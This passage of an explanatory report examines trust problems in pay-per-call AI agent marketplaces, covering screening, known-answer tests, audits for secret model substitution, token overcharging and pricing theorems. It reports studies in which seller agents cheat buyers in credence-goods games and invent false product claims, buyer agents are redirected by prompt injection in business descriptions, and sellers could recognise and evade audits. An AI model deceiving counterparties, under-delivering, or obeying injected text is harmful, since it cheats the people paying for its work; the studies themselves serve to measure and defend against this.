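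In screening, the side that lacks information moves first by offering a choice of contracts, then learns from what the other side picks. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) describes insurers that can't tell which customers are likely to have accidents. They offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one, and the high-risk customers choose full cover. Low-risk customers are worse off, because they have to accept partial cover to set themselves apart. If there are few high-risk customers, no set of contracts is stable, because a rival can always profit by offering a different one.

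A buyer agent could screen sellers in a similar way. Suppose that careful sellers are right 95% of the time and careless ones 60%. (This roughly matches the earlier values of 10 and 2 cents if a right answer gains the buyer 11 cents and a wrong one costs it 12.) The buyer lets each seller choose between a flat 2 cents and a contract that pays 10 cents for a right answer but requires a 12-cent deposit, which the seller loses if the answer is wrong. On average, the deposit contract pays a careful seller 8.9 cents and a careless one 1.2. The careless seller does better with the flat 2 cents, but that wouldn't cover the careful seller's costs, so the buyer can tell them apart by what they choose. This works only if the buyer can prove that an answer is wrong.

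Mittal proposes a credential that sellers earn by passing tests. Let *g* be the extra amount a seller earns when buyers believe it is reliable. The credential separates the two kinds of seller if it costs a reliable seller no more than *g* and an unreliable one more than *g*. In the cents example, *g* is 8 cents a call (10 minus 2). If being reliable costs a seller 3 cents more per call, it will choose to be reliable only if the credential costs it no more than the remaining 5 cents.

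This condition assumes that some tasks have checkable answers and that a reliable seller can pass the tests more cheaply than an unreliable one. Mittal also counts lost future business as part of the cost of cheating, which assumes that sellers' identities last. Where these assumptions fail, Mittal accepts that the lemons problem may have no protocol-level solution. Due-diligence reports may not meet these assumptions because they often have no agreed right answer, and a seller that can cheaply open a new wallet has little to lose by abandoning the old one.

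Kurlat and Scheuer (2020), in *Signaling to Experts*, find that when some buyers can partly judge quality for themselves, some good sellers skip costly signals, such as credentials, and sell to those buyers.

### Known-answer tests

A buyer agent can judge quality itself by sending a seller tasks whose answers it already knows. If the results are independent, a seller that is right 60% of the time has a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of passing ten such tests, while one that is right 95% of the time has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰). A perfect score is therefore strong evidence of a careful seller, but two in five careful sellers will fail at least one test.

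The tests are expensive compared with a single call. Suppose calls cost 5 cents and half of the sellers are careful. Ten tests cost 50 cents, and the buyer may have to test several sellers before one passes. In return, the buyer gets calls worth 9.9 cents on average from a seller with a perfect score, rather than 6 cents from an untested one.

| Pass mark | Careful sellers that pass | Careless sellers that pass | Average cost of finding a seller that passes | Purchases needed to recover it |
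|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 60% | 0.6% | $1.65 | 43 |
| 9 out of 10 | 91% | 4.6% | $1.04 | 29 |
| 8 out of 10 | 99% | 17% | $0.87 | 31 |

Testing is worth the cost for a buyer that will make hundreds of calls, but not for one that wants a single five-cent call. The tests recover their cost soonest when the buyer allows one mistake. A buyer that insists on a perfect score can stop at the first wrong answer, which reduces the purchases from 43 to 23.

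Testing can also make sense for a single purchase if a mistake would be costly enough. In the forty-cent example, ten trial reports would cost $4 per seller, which is very little compared with a $20,000 payment. Finding test cases is harder, because the user's agent would need ten companies whose condition it already knows but the report agent can't simply look up.

Data services are much easier to test. In one task from *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), 12 AI configurations each paid 3 cents in total through x402 for two share-price quotes and two company filing sheets, and a program checked the answers. At that average price, ten test purchases would cost 7.5 cents.

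Sharing results makes tests worthwhile even for occasional buyers. If 100 buyers split the $1.65 cost of finding a seller with a perfect score, each pays less than 2 cents and gains almost 4 cents on its first call. A marketplace operator could also run the tests. Ten five-cent calls would cost it 50 cents, while removing a bad seller might gain it $4 a month. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) suggests that choosing tasks carefully could reduce costs further, because evaluating an agent can then take fewer tasks and the cost of choosing them can be spread over many evaluations.

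Buyers then have to trust whoever ran the tests. Mittal proposes that independent testers publish signed records, which anyone could check by repeating the test, and put up money that they would lose if they inflated the results. This should catch invented scores, but Mittal concedes that it may miss a biased choice of questions. Publishing the questions also lets a careless seller store the answers, so testers would need a steady supply of new questions.

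A seller that recognises a test can take more care with it than with ordinary work, so tests should look like normal requests and come from unfamiliar wallets. Buyers also need to repeat them, because a seller can change its model after passing. If sellers change models every month, a buyer that accepts nine right answers out of ten has to make its 29 purchases within the month to recover the cost.

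## How can a seller deliver less than it charges for?

A seller that has passed a buyer's tests still chooses which model does the work and how much work it does for the money, and the buyer can't see either choice. In the forty-cent example, the summarising agent pays a provider $0.02 for a call to a particular language model. The provider could run a cheaper model under the same name. It could also run the right model but shorten its reasoning, or pad the answer if it charges by length.

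### An audit of model resellers

The most detailed evidence of sellers swapping models comes from outside agent marketplaces. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Their customers find the official services too expensive or live where those services are unavailable. The researchers found 17 resellers by following web addresses in the code behind research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time of writing.

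The researchers audited three resellers in depth between September and December 2025. They tested eight models at each, or 24 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model). They mainly used a fingerprint test, which sends a model chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. The same test correctly identified all eight models on the official services.

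Accuracy fell too, but not always where the fingerprint test failed.

| Model on sale | Resellers | Closest match in the fingerprint test | Accuracy compared with the official service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | All three | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 47 points lower on medical exam questions |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | One | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length | 39 points lower on competition mathematics |
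| GPT-5 | Two | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 to 8 points lower on competition mathematics |

Google's own service answered 83.82% of the medical questions correctly, while the resellers averaged about 37%. All three resellers had passed the fingerprint test for that model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or reduced to save money. The GPT-5 result, by contrast, is surprisingly good. A model as small as GLM-4-9B would be unlikely to come so close to GPT-5 on hard mathematics, so the match to GLM-4-9B may be wrong, or the resellers may have swapped the model on only some of the calls.

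A higher price did not protect buyers. One reseller charged the full official price for GPT-5 at an endpoint that matched GLM-4-9B. The study found no relation between price and lost accuracy, though with only 24 endpoints it could easily have missed a modest one.

### What a failed fingerprint proves

Zhang and colleagues checked their test on six endpoints of their own, three of which secretly served a different model from the one advertised. The test wrongly failed endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and wrongly passed the others 5% of the time. At a 3% error rate, testing 24 endpoints that all served the advertised model would produce fewer than one false failure on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain eleven failures.

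A failure is evidence of a mismatch, but it doesn't prove which model was running or show whether the mismatch was intentional, since a misconfigured server could produce the same result. Four of the eleven failures matched a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller has no obvious reason to make that swap on purpose.

Passing the fingerprint test proves even less, because a close imitation could pass and the seller could change models the next day. The Gemini endpoints passed, but the medical exam, a known-answer test, showed that they got most of its questions wrong.

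The researchers also didn't sample these resellers from agent marketplaces. They found 17 resellers through academic code, chose these three for their popularity and range of models, and don't extend their results to the other 14. The audit shows that sellers of model access can get away with large shortfalls, but we can't use it to estimate how many sellers on x402 do the same.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which are more conventional businesses that sell many companies' models through a single account. They found models substituted without notice, lost context and charges that differed from the advertised prices.

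Some of their checks need no special tools. In one, they held a 25-turn conversation, stated a preference early, changed it midway and asked for it at the end. A gateway that drops earlier text to save money is likely to get this wrong. In another, they made their own count of the tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) and multiplied it by the published prices to check the bill.

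### What a seller gains by swapping some calls

Suppose that the two-cent model call costs the provider 1 cent with the advertised model and 0.1 cents with a cheaper one. If the provider charges *p*, the advertised model costs *c*, the cheaper one costs *d*, and the provider swaps a share *s* of calls, its average profit per call is

*p − c + s(c − d)*

An honest provider earns 2 − 1 = 1 cent per call. One that swaps 30% of calls earns 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27 cents per call on average, and one that swaps every call earns 1.9 cents. The partial swap gives up most of the possible gain, but it is harder to detect because 70% of the answers are genuine.

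The buyer can lose much more than the seller gains. If a swapped call is worth 2 cents to the buyer instead of 10, like the bad and good calls in the earlier example, swapping 30% of calls costs the buyer an average of 2.4 cents per call, about nine times the seller's extra profit.

### Detecting substitution from text alone

An auditor who sees only text can often tell which model wrote it, because models have habits. For example, a model asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random favours some options over others. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put five such questions to a seller 50 times each and compare the answers with a stored record from a trusted source, usually the official service. The test is very accurate when the seller has replaced the model completely. For the four models they examined most closely, the 250 requests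 gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 in total.

A seller that swaps models on only some calls is harder to catch, because most of its answers carry no evidence of the swap. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave an early description of the problem and found that text alone was weak evidence of a swap. Their classifiers did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from a compressed version of itself, so they pointed to hardware that can prove which model ran.

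Text-based tests have improved since then. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) present IRIS, a test that prompts a model for random digits or strings. It calculates in advance how many requests it will need. That number is roughly inversely proportional to the share of calls swapped, so catching a 5% swap takes about six times as many requests as catching a 30% one. For pairs of models whose answers differed enough, IRIS caught a 30% swap 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest endpoints.

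*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tests for smaller shares. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each returned answer would be under it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift the results for all answers together, so the auditor first corrects for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still unusually improbable. An endpoint fails if there are more than five to eight of these in 200, with the exact limit depending on the model and the type of request.

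The table shows their detection rates alongside the seller's gain in the two-cent example. Each rate is the median over 16 combinations of advertised model, substitute and type of request.

| Share of calls swapped | Seller's extra profit per call | Caught with 100 requests | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.045 cents | 31% | 55% | 82% |
| 10% | 0.09 cents | 88% | 99% | 100% |
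| 25% | 0.225 cents | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With most substitutes, a seller that wants to avoid detection therefore has to settle for a very small gain. The exception was the previous release of the same model. On longer answers, when that release ran on its developer's own platform, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of 400 requests. These detection rates come from mixtures the researchers made from real answers, not from live sellers caught substituting. The researchers did measure false alarms on live services, and the rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees.

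The test from Mei and colleagues requires a copy of the advertised model, so it can't be used for models that their developers keep private, such as GPT-5. The test from Miao and colleagues requires only access to the official service, and it can also estimate the share of calls a seller swaps. In simulations with half the calls swapped, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points after 250 requests and 3 points after 1,000.

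Harmless differences can also make a seller fail an audit. When Miao and colleagues kept a DeepSeek model but told it to answer in a particular data format, the model failed at least 99% of audits. In a live trial of IRIS, 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model gave measurably different answers because of differences in numerical precision and software. A buyer should therefore ask a seller about its settings before accusing it of swapping the model.

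A seller may recognise an audit and treat it differently, as with known-answer tests. A buyer that asks for a random colour 50 times is easy to spot, whereas the ordinary requests that Mei and colleagues use are harder to spot.

Fixed prices are one of two features of pay-per-call marketplaces that make all of these tests harder to use. The audits are cheap because they used short requests billed by the token, but at 2 cents per call, 200 requests cost $4 and 250 cost $5. If a $4 audit led the buyer in the two-cent example to switch from the swapping seller to an honest one, it would pay for itself after 167 calls.

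The other is that most seller agents don't sell raw access to a model. A report agent adds its own instructions and data, and it may not answer a question about colours at all. In the forty-cent example, only the summarising agent buys a model call directly, so only it could run these tests, even though the user's agent bears the risk of a bad summary.

### Paying per call, per token or per character

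A seller that uses the right model still decides how much work to do, and the pricing unit affects that decision. The table assumes that the seller cares only about its profit on the current sale.

| Price | How the seller can gain | What it can't gain from | Who pays when a job needs more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per call | Reason less, write less, use a cheaper model | Padding the text or miscounting tokens | Seller |
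| Per token, including hidden reasoning | Pad the text or the reasoning, overcount tokens, use a cheaper model | Cutting the job short | Buyer |
| Per character of visible text | Pad the text, reason less, use a cheaper model | Miscounting tokens | Buyer for the text, seller for the reasoning |

No unit removes the incentive to swap models, since a cheaper model lowers the seller's costs under all three.

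Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compare metered prices, which rise with the work done, with fixed ones. In their model, a supplier can make more attempts at an answer before returning one. Leaving aside delays and the harm from wrong answers, extra attempts are worth making if

*v × Δq > Δc*

where *v* is the value of a right answer to the buyer, *Δq* is the increase in the chance of getting one, and *Δc* is the extra cost.

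Suppose a second attempt costs the seller 0.5 cents and raises the chance of a right answer by 4 percentage points, so it is worth making if a right answer is worth more than 12.5 cents to the buyer. A seller paid a fixed 2 cents won't make the attempt for any buyer, even those for whom it is worthwhile, because it adds to the seller's costs and brings in no extra revenue. A seller that can charge an extra 0.6 cents for the attempt will make it for every buyer, including those for whom a right answer is worth only 10 cents and the attempt isn't worth its cost.

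Feng and Stiller also measured costs on 106 programming tasks. For the three models with published prices, metered bills rose faster than computing costs in every configuration as the number of attempts increased, so a seller that controlled the number of attempts would have had reason to raise it. Under a fixed price, a company that chooses the number of attempts has no reason to economise if another company pays for the computing.

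In the forty-cent example, the bigger danger is that the report agent does too little work. A second attempt that cut the chance of a $20,000 loss by 4 percentage points would be worth $800 to the user, but the agent would earn nothing extra for it because its price is fixed.

Metering by the token creates the opposite problem, because a seller can charge more by padding its answers. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways for a dishonest provider to lengthen answers and found that all five raised the bill substantially while leaving the answers about as useful as before. Checking the model's identity and counting the tokens would not expose the padding, because the model is the right one and the tokens are real. The paper proposes a separate audit that checks the answers for padding.

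### Misreported tokens

A seller that charges per token can also overcharge by reporting more tokens than its model produced, without changing the text. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. "Damascus" might be two tokens or four, and a buyer that receives only the word can't tell which the model produced. If the model produced two and the provider reports four, the provider doubles its revenue for the word at no extra cost.

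Misreporting also undermines price comparison. A dishonest provider could advertise half its rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens and charge as much as the rival for each answer. A buyer agent that chose the lowest advertised price would pick the dishonest provider and save nothing.

Requiring providers to disclose how likely each token was would help, because an unnatural split of the text into tokens would look improbable. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is computationally hard, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. In their experiments with a small Llama model, a simple method overcharged by up to 11.2% when the model chose from a wide range of tokens, but by only 0.28% when the range was narrowest.

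Their main result concerns prices that add up token by token. Among these, the only ones that remove the incentive to misreport are linear in characters:

*price = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + …*

where *n₁* is the number of times the first character in the alphabet appears in the text, *c₁* is the price of that character, and so on. If every character has the same price, the bill is simply that price times the length of the text.

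If two ways of splitting the same text had different prices, the provider would report the more expensive one. To prevent this, every way of splitting a text must cost the same. One way is to split it into single characters, so the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters.

The result assumes that the provider returns the text unchanged and misreports only how it was split into tokens, and that the buyer cares only about the text. It applies only when the total price is the sum of the prices of individual tokens. A fixed price per call also removes the incentive to misreport tokens, since the count no longer affects the bill, but it brings back the incentive to do less work. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a price per character does not stop a provider from making its answers longer.

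Charging by the character instead of the token would make a provider's profit vary more from text to text, because its computing costs would still depend on tokens. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens, spends $8 to generate them and averages four characters per token. The equivalent price is $2.50 per million characters. If a text averages only two characters per token, a million characters take half a million tokens, which cost $4 to generate, so the provider loses $1.50.

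In the experiments, a provider with a 20% margin under token pricing would still have made a profit on 92.4% of a Llama model's answers under character pricing. The answers that lost money were often in languages other than English, so a provider that charged the same price for every character would have a reason to neglect those languages. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, which could help with languages that use their own scripts.

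### The hidden-reasoning theorem

Charging per character works because the buyer can count the characters it receives. But many models produce long reasoning before they answer, which costs the seller money and never reaches the buyer. If the seller bills for the reasoning, the buyer has to trust the seller's count. If the seller bills only for the visible answer, it takes on a cost it can't fully predict.

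In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, from May 2026, Ling and colleagues prove that no price based on visible output can solve this. Suppose that the same visible answer can cost the seller as little as *L* or as much as *H*, depending on how much hidden reasoning went into it. The seller can't charge different prices for identical answers, so it sets one price, *P*. A buyer whose request was cheap pays *P/L* times its cost. A buyer whose request was expensive costs the seller *H/P* times what it pays. Multiplying the two gives

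*(P/L) × (H/P) = H/L*

The price cancels out. Lowering one ratio always raises the other, and the larger of the two can never be less than the square root of *H/L*. If an answer costs between 1 and 9 cents, the choices look like this:

| Price | What a cheap request's buyer pays, relative to cost | What an expensive request costs the seller, relative to the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1 times | 9 times |
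| 3 cents | 3 times | 3 times |
| 9 cents | 9 times | 1 times |

A price can therefore be fair to buyers with cheap requests or protect the seller from expensive ones, but not both. The theorem also puts the limit in terms of tokens. If hidden tokens cost as much as visible ones and there can be up to *Θ* hidden tokens for each visible one, the larger ratio is at least

*√(1 + Θ)*

With five hidden tokens for each visible one, this is about 2.4.

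A seller's costs may vary widely in practice. Ling and colleagues estimate that a buyer could raise them by a factor of 35 to 3,213 across ten commercial models. These figures are rough because the researchers took the amount of hidden reasoning from published research rather than measuring it directly. Buyers can also raise costs without meaning any harm. In collections of real requests, between 15% and 25% caused more than a fivefold increase in reasoning.

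A seller can narrow the range by capping how long the model reasons, but hard questions may then get too little reasoning. It can also charge more for visible text that usually follows long reasoning. In tests by Ling and colleagues, this kind of pricing cut the seller's reasoning cost per call by 47%, which only partly solves the problem.

The theorem also covers fixed prices, because a fixed price is the same for every answer. Ling and colleagues counted up to 2,835 x402 services that do work whose cost varies, such as research or writing code, and almost all of them charged a fixed price. The median price was one cent, and 95% charged 50 cents or less.

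When a service that charges one cent per call receives a question that needs five cents of reasoning, it can take the loss, refuse the job or stop the model early. Stopping early is the easiest to hide. Zhang and colleagues suspect the Gemini resellers did this, since their answers came from the right model but were mostly wrong. Checking the model's identity doesn't catch this, and with a fixed price the buyer has no token count to dispute. The buyer has to test the answers or pay only for correct ones.

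## How do AI agents behave as buyers and sellers?

At a fixed price, a report agent gains by doing less work than the job needs if the buyer can't tell. Economists call such a service, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after receiving it, a credence good. In car repair, for example, the mechanic both decides what the car needs and sells the work, and a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

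Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested how AI agents trade in this kind of market, using copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. They used a game that Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter had run with people in 2011, so their results can be compared with human results.

### The credence-goods game

Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be large or small, and doesn't know which. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either kind, while a basic treatment costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, but the buyer has to pay even if the treatment fails. A buyer that stays out of the market receives 1.6.

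Each seller first posts a price for each treatment. Buyers compare the prices and pick a seller, which then learns the size of the problem, chooses a treatment and charges for it. In the forty-cent example, a small problem would be a supplier whose registry entries show everything that matters, and a large one would be a supplier whose trouble appears only in court records. The report agent learns which kind of supplier it is dealing with, but the user's agent sees only the finished report.

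A seller can cheat by giving the basic treatment for a large problem (under-treatment), giving the thorough treatment for a small problem (over-treatment), or charging for the thorough treatment but giving the basic one (overcharging). Honest treatment costs 4 on average and is worth 10 to the buyer, so each honest trade creates a surplus of 6, and four trades create 24. Standard theory predicts how much of this surplus selfish, well-informed players would achieve.

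With no rules, a selfish seller always gives the basic treatment and charges the higher price, *p*. Buyers expect this, so a purchase is worth

*0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p*

to them, and they buy only if that is at least 1.6. Prices are whole numbers, so buyers pay at most 3. Each buyer then earns 2 and each seller 1 on average, for a total of 12, half of what honest trade would create.

Now suppose the buyer can verify which treatment it received, so the seller has to charge the matching price. The seller will favour whichever treatment has the larger markup. If it charges 3 for basic work and 7 for thorough work, it earns 1 either way and has no reason to misdiagnose. The buyer pays 5 on average and is left with 5. A seller that always gave the thorough treatment at 7 would leave the buyer with 3, and one that always gave the basic treatment at 3 would leave it with 2. Buyers should therefore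 choose sellers with equal markups, and the total rises to 24. This assumes a seller with nothing to gain from cheating is honest.

Under liability, the seller must solve the problem. It still charges the higher price every time, but this only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Competition brings the price down to 5, one more than the average cost, and the total is again 24.

### One meeting

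Erlei and Meub gave the sellers one of four instructions: no stated objective, maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness towards the buyer, or maximise the buyer's and seller's combined payoff. They ran 50 one-off markets for each combination of rule and instruction, or 600 in all. The table shows the average prices for basic and thorough treatment under the first two instructions, and whether buyers accepted them.

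| Rule | Theory | No stated objective | Own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Thorough 3 | 5 and 8, nobody bought | 5 and 7, nobody bought |
| Verifiable treatment | 3 and 7 | 4 and 7, everyone bought | 5 and 9, nobody bought |
| Liability | Thorough 5 | 8 and 8, everyone bought | 8 and 8, everyone bought |

Without rules, both kinds of seller always planned to charge the price of thorough work but do basic work. Buyers were right to refuse, since they could expect to lose 2 at a price of 7. Only the sellers told to maximise the combined payoff attracted buyers, by setting prices so low that they lost money themselves.

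When buyers could verify the treatment, none accepted prices of 5 and 9, which give the seller a markup of 3 on either treatment and so in theory signal honesty. Every buyer accepted prices of 4 and 7, which make basic work more profitable for the seller, even though the expected gain was 1 and staying out paid 1.6. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyer agents responded to the price level and ignored what the markups revealed about the seller's incentives. The buyers that refused equal markups avoided a loss, though, because those sellers planned to under-treat anyway.

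Liability brought every buyer into the market under all four instructions, as the theory predicted. But at a price of 8, a seller kept 4 of the 6 in gains from a trade, rather than the predicted 1. The game also enforces the duty perfectly, which no court could do for a forty-cent report.

### Sixteen rounds

Erlei and Meub then let the same agents trade for 16 rounds without liability, with 15 markets per condition. In half of the conditions, buyers could recognise each seller from round to round and so remember how it had treated them. There were no public ratings.

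Repeated rounds brought buyers into the market but did not make sellers honest. With selfish sellers and no rules, hardly anyone bought in the first round. Prices then fell quickly, and most buyers were trading by the fourth. The table shows the share of large problems that received only the basic treatment, alongside the 2011 results for people.

| Rule | People | No stated objective | Own payoff | Fairness | Combined payoff |
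|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, sellers anonymous | 73% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| None, sellers recognisable | 64% | 87% | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| Verifiable, sellers anonymous | 53% | 100% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Verifiable, sellers recognisable | 36% | 99% | 100% | 2% | 13% |

The seller's instructions affect cheating far more than the rules do. Among people, verification and recognition each reduced cheating, and together they halved it. Among GPT-5.1 sellers that weren't told to consider the buyer, the only noticeable drop in cheating was from 100% to 87%. Buyer agents also tended to converge on the cheapest offer. With no rules and no stated objective, an active seller served about three of the four buyers on average, twice as many as in the human markets.

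Recognition cut buyers' total income over the 16 rounds from $160 to $55 when sellers maximised their own payoff and there were no rules, but raised it from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated objective. Erlei and Meub take this as a sign that reputation has ambiguous effects on AI agents.

However, much of the difference seems to come from chance variation in problem size. The sellers that maximised their own payoff gave every buyer the basic treatment in both conditions, so a purchase succeeded only if the problem was small. The reported incomes imply that about 69% of purchases were for small problems when sellers were anonymous, and 47% when buyers could recognise them. Buyers didn't know the size of their problems, so they can't have caused this gap. If half the purchases in each condition had been for small problems, buyers would have earned about $79 when sellers were anonymous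 and $67 when they were recognisable.

The same correction removes an apparent loss of income from verification. For sellers with no stated objective and no reputation, total income per round was 14.6 without rules and 8.0 with verifiable treatment, but with an even split the figures would be about 10.7 and 11.9. The rates of under-treatment are therefore better evidence than the incomes. They show that recognition helped a little with one kind of seller and not at all with the other, and that verification did not make either kind honest.

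Instructing sellers to be fair worked, but their owners may not want to do so. Without rules, and with anonymous sellers, fair sellers earned nothing on average, while those with no stated objective earned about 2 per round. With verification, fair sellers earned more than any others, at 0.85 per round when sellers were anonymous and 1.15 when they were recognisable, because overcharging was impossible and fair sellers kept their prices higher. However, they over-treated at least a quarter of small problems in most conditions.

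### Which offer a buyer takes

The buyers in this game could compare four sellers at once. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied a harder search. In Microsoft's simulated market, 100 customer agents looked for a Mexican restaurant or a building contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer agent searched a directory, messaged businesses, received proposals and paid for one. It succeeded if the purchase included everything the customer had asked for, and a lower price counted as a better result.

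When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome. With an ordinary keyword search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with its reasoning set to minimal) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses.

One reason may be that the agents rarely waited. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and hardly ever the third. The 60% was GPT-4.1's rate with contractors, where it took the third proposal 13% of the time. Being first in the search results mattered much less, and the stronger models chose about equally among three identical businesses in different positions. If live buyers behave the same way, a fast reply could be worth more to a seller than a paid place at the top of a directory. A report agent can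 send its terms before it does any work, so a buyer can't judge its report by how fast it replies.

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, or spread fears about rivals. Others used prompt injection, text written to look like an instruction to the agent reading it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to the strongest injection. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. A buyer agent's resistance to this kind of fraud depends heavily on which model its owner chose.

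### Invented claims

The researchers added the awards and reviews themselves, but seller agents also invent claims on their own when they compete for sales. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models part of a real product's record and asked them to write a listing that would compete with rivals' listings. The team then checked the added claims against the full record, so correct guesses did not count against the seller.

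Even when sellers were told to be honest, between 63% and 80% of the claims they added under competitive pressure were false, depending on the model and the kind of pressure. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of the instruction, and only a warning about the penalty for lying helped much. When sellers were told to win at all costs, the warning lowered the share of false claims to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the share stayed above 70% for two open models.

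Lying also worked on AI buyers. When one of two listings for the same product contained invented features, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that listing at least 95% of the time. The buyers couldn't check the claims, so this shows only that they took them at face value. A buyer agent that reads a seller's own card would probably do the same.

A marketplace operator usually can't check such claims either, but it can count complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty, called CARP, that uses nothing else. Each round, a seller's reputation *r*, between 0 and 1, falls by

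*c × (1 + λr) × (D − τ)*

if its complaint rate *D* is above a threshold *τ*, and does not fall otherwise. The constant *c* sets how severe the penalty is. The threshold protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and the threshold was 7.5%. The term *λr* makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers are less likely to question what those sellers claim. With *λ* at 3.6, the same excess of complaints costs a seller with a perfect reputation 4.6 times as much as one with none.

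Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 96% under three established reputation formulas. The penalty protected buyers partly by moving sales away from sellers with low reputations. By itself, it barely changed how much sellers lied. They lied less only when the researchers also gave them a short note after each fall in reputation, telling them to reconsider whatever might have caused it. With a version of the note that stayed in the agent's memory, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Explaining the rule in the prompt every round was much less effective.

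The design has two weak points in a pay-per-call marketplace. A seller's owner controls what the agent reads and could remove the note. The penalty also depends on buyers complaining. If fewer than 7.5% of misled buyers complained, even a seller that misled everyone would stay below the threshold. A user who lost $20,000 but blamed the supplier would not be counted in the complaint figures.

### Bids and pay

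Unlike the studies so far, *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) gave buyers as well as sellers the chance to cheat. In its market, 25 agents built on five inexpensive models both bought and sold work such as data analysis and document editing. Sellers submitted sealed bids, which rivals couldn't see. The buyer had to pay at least half of the winning bid and decided whether to pay the rest after inspecting the work.

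When agents traded, each completed task created 1.58 times as much value, after computing costs, as when they did all their own tasks. But buyers underpaid for 14% of the work that met the benchmark's standard for adequacy. They recognised excellent work and complete failures, but what they paid for poor work that still had some value was only weakly correlated with its quality (0.16). A buyer can't underpay like this under x402's fixed prices.

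Choosing a seller, evaluating the result and deciding on a payment also used computing. In Diagon, these costs made contracts for single tasks unprofitable, so Liu and colleagues had to bundle ten similar tasks into each contract. Such costs are a serious obstacle for calls priced at a cent or less, because a buyer agent that thinks carefully about each call may spend more on thinking than on the call. It therefore has good reason to buy by habit or by price.

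Two changes to Diagon's rules had unexpected results. When agents could see which company's model a trading partner used, they traded much more within their own model family, and quality did not improve. When the poorest agents were replaced faster, both quality and wealth fell.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* compared flat fees with pay that depends on results. In each round, agents either bid for jobs or trained to improve their skills. Under a flat fee, better work improved only an agent's reputation. When pay also rose with the measured quality of the work, average client utility, a score that combines quality and price, increased from 0.31 to 0.66. Agents also trained more on average, but this effect was less consistent. In the main experiments, a formula set the quality of each job based on the agent's skill, so an agent could neglect its training but could not choose to do worse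 work on a job it had won. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether such pay would stop a summarising agent from using a cheaper model. It also depends on the marketplace measuring quality accurately, which is the main difficulty with credence goods.

The same study found that publishing the winning prices from each round lowered later winning bids from 71% to 61% of the client's budget and reduced training. Price competition can also bankrupt sellers. In one experiment in *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five seller agents sold an identical product to simple programs that bought from the cheapest of three sellers. Over a simulated year, 87% of the sellers went bankrupt when they ran on Gemini 3 Flash and 67% when they ran on GPT-5.4, mostly because they undercut one another until they were selling below cost. None went bankrupt when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The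 price wars got worse when buyers compared all five sellers. Buyer agents that can check every price in a directory may therefore leave careful sellers with too little to cover the cost of their work.

### Does reputation help?

The studies seem to disagree about reputation, partly because they ask different questions.

| Study | What the record contained | Who decided how to use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
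| Erlei and Meub | A buyer's own history with each seller | Buyer agents | Less cheating by sellers with no stated objective, no change in those that maximised their own payoff |
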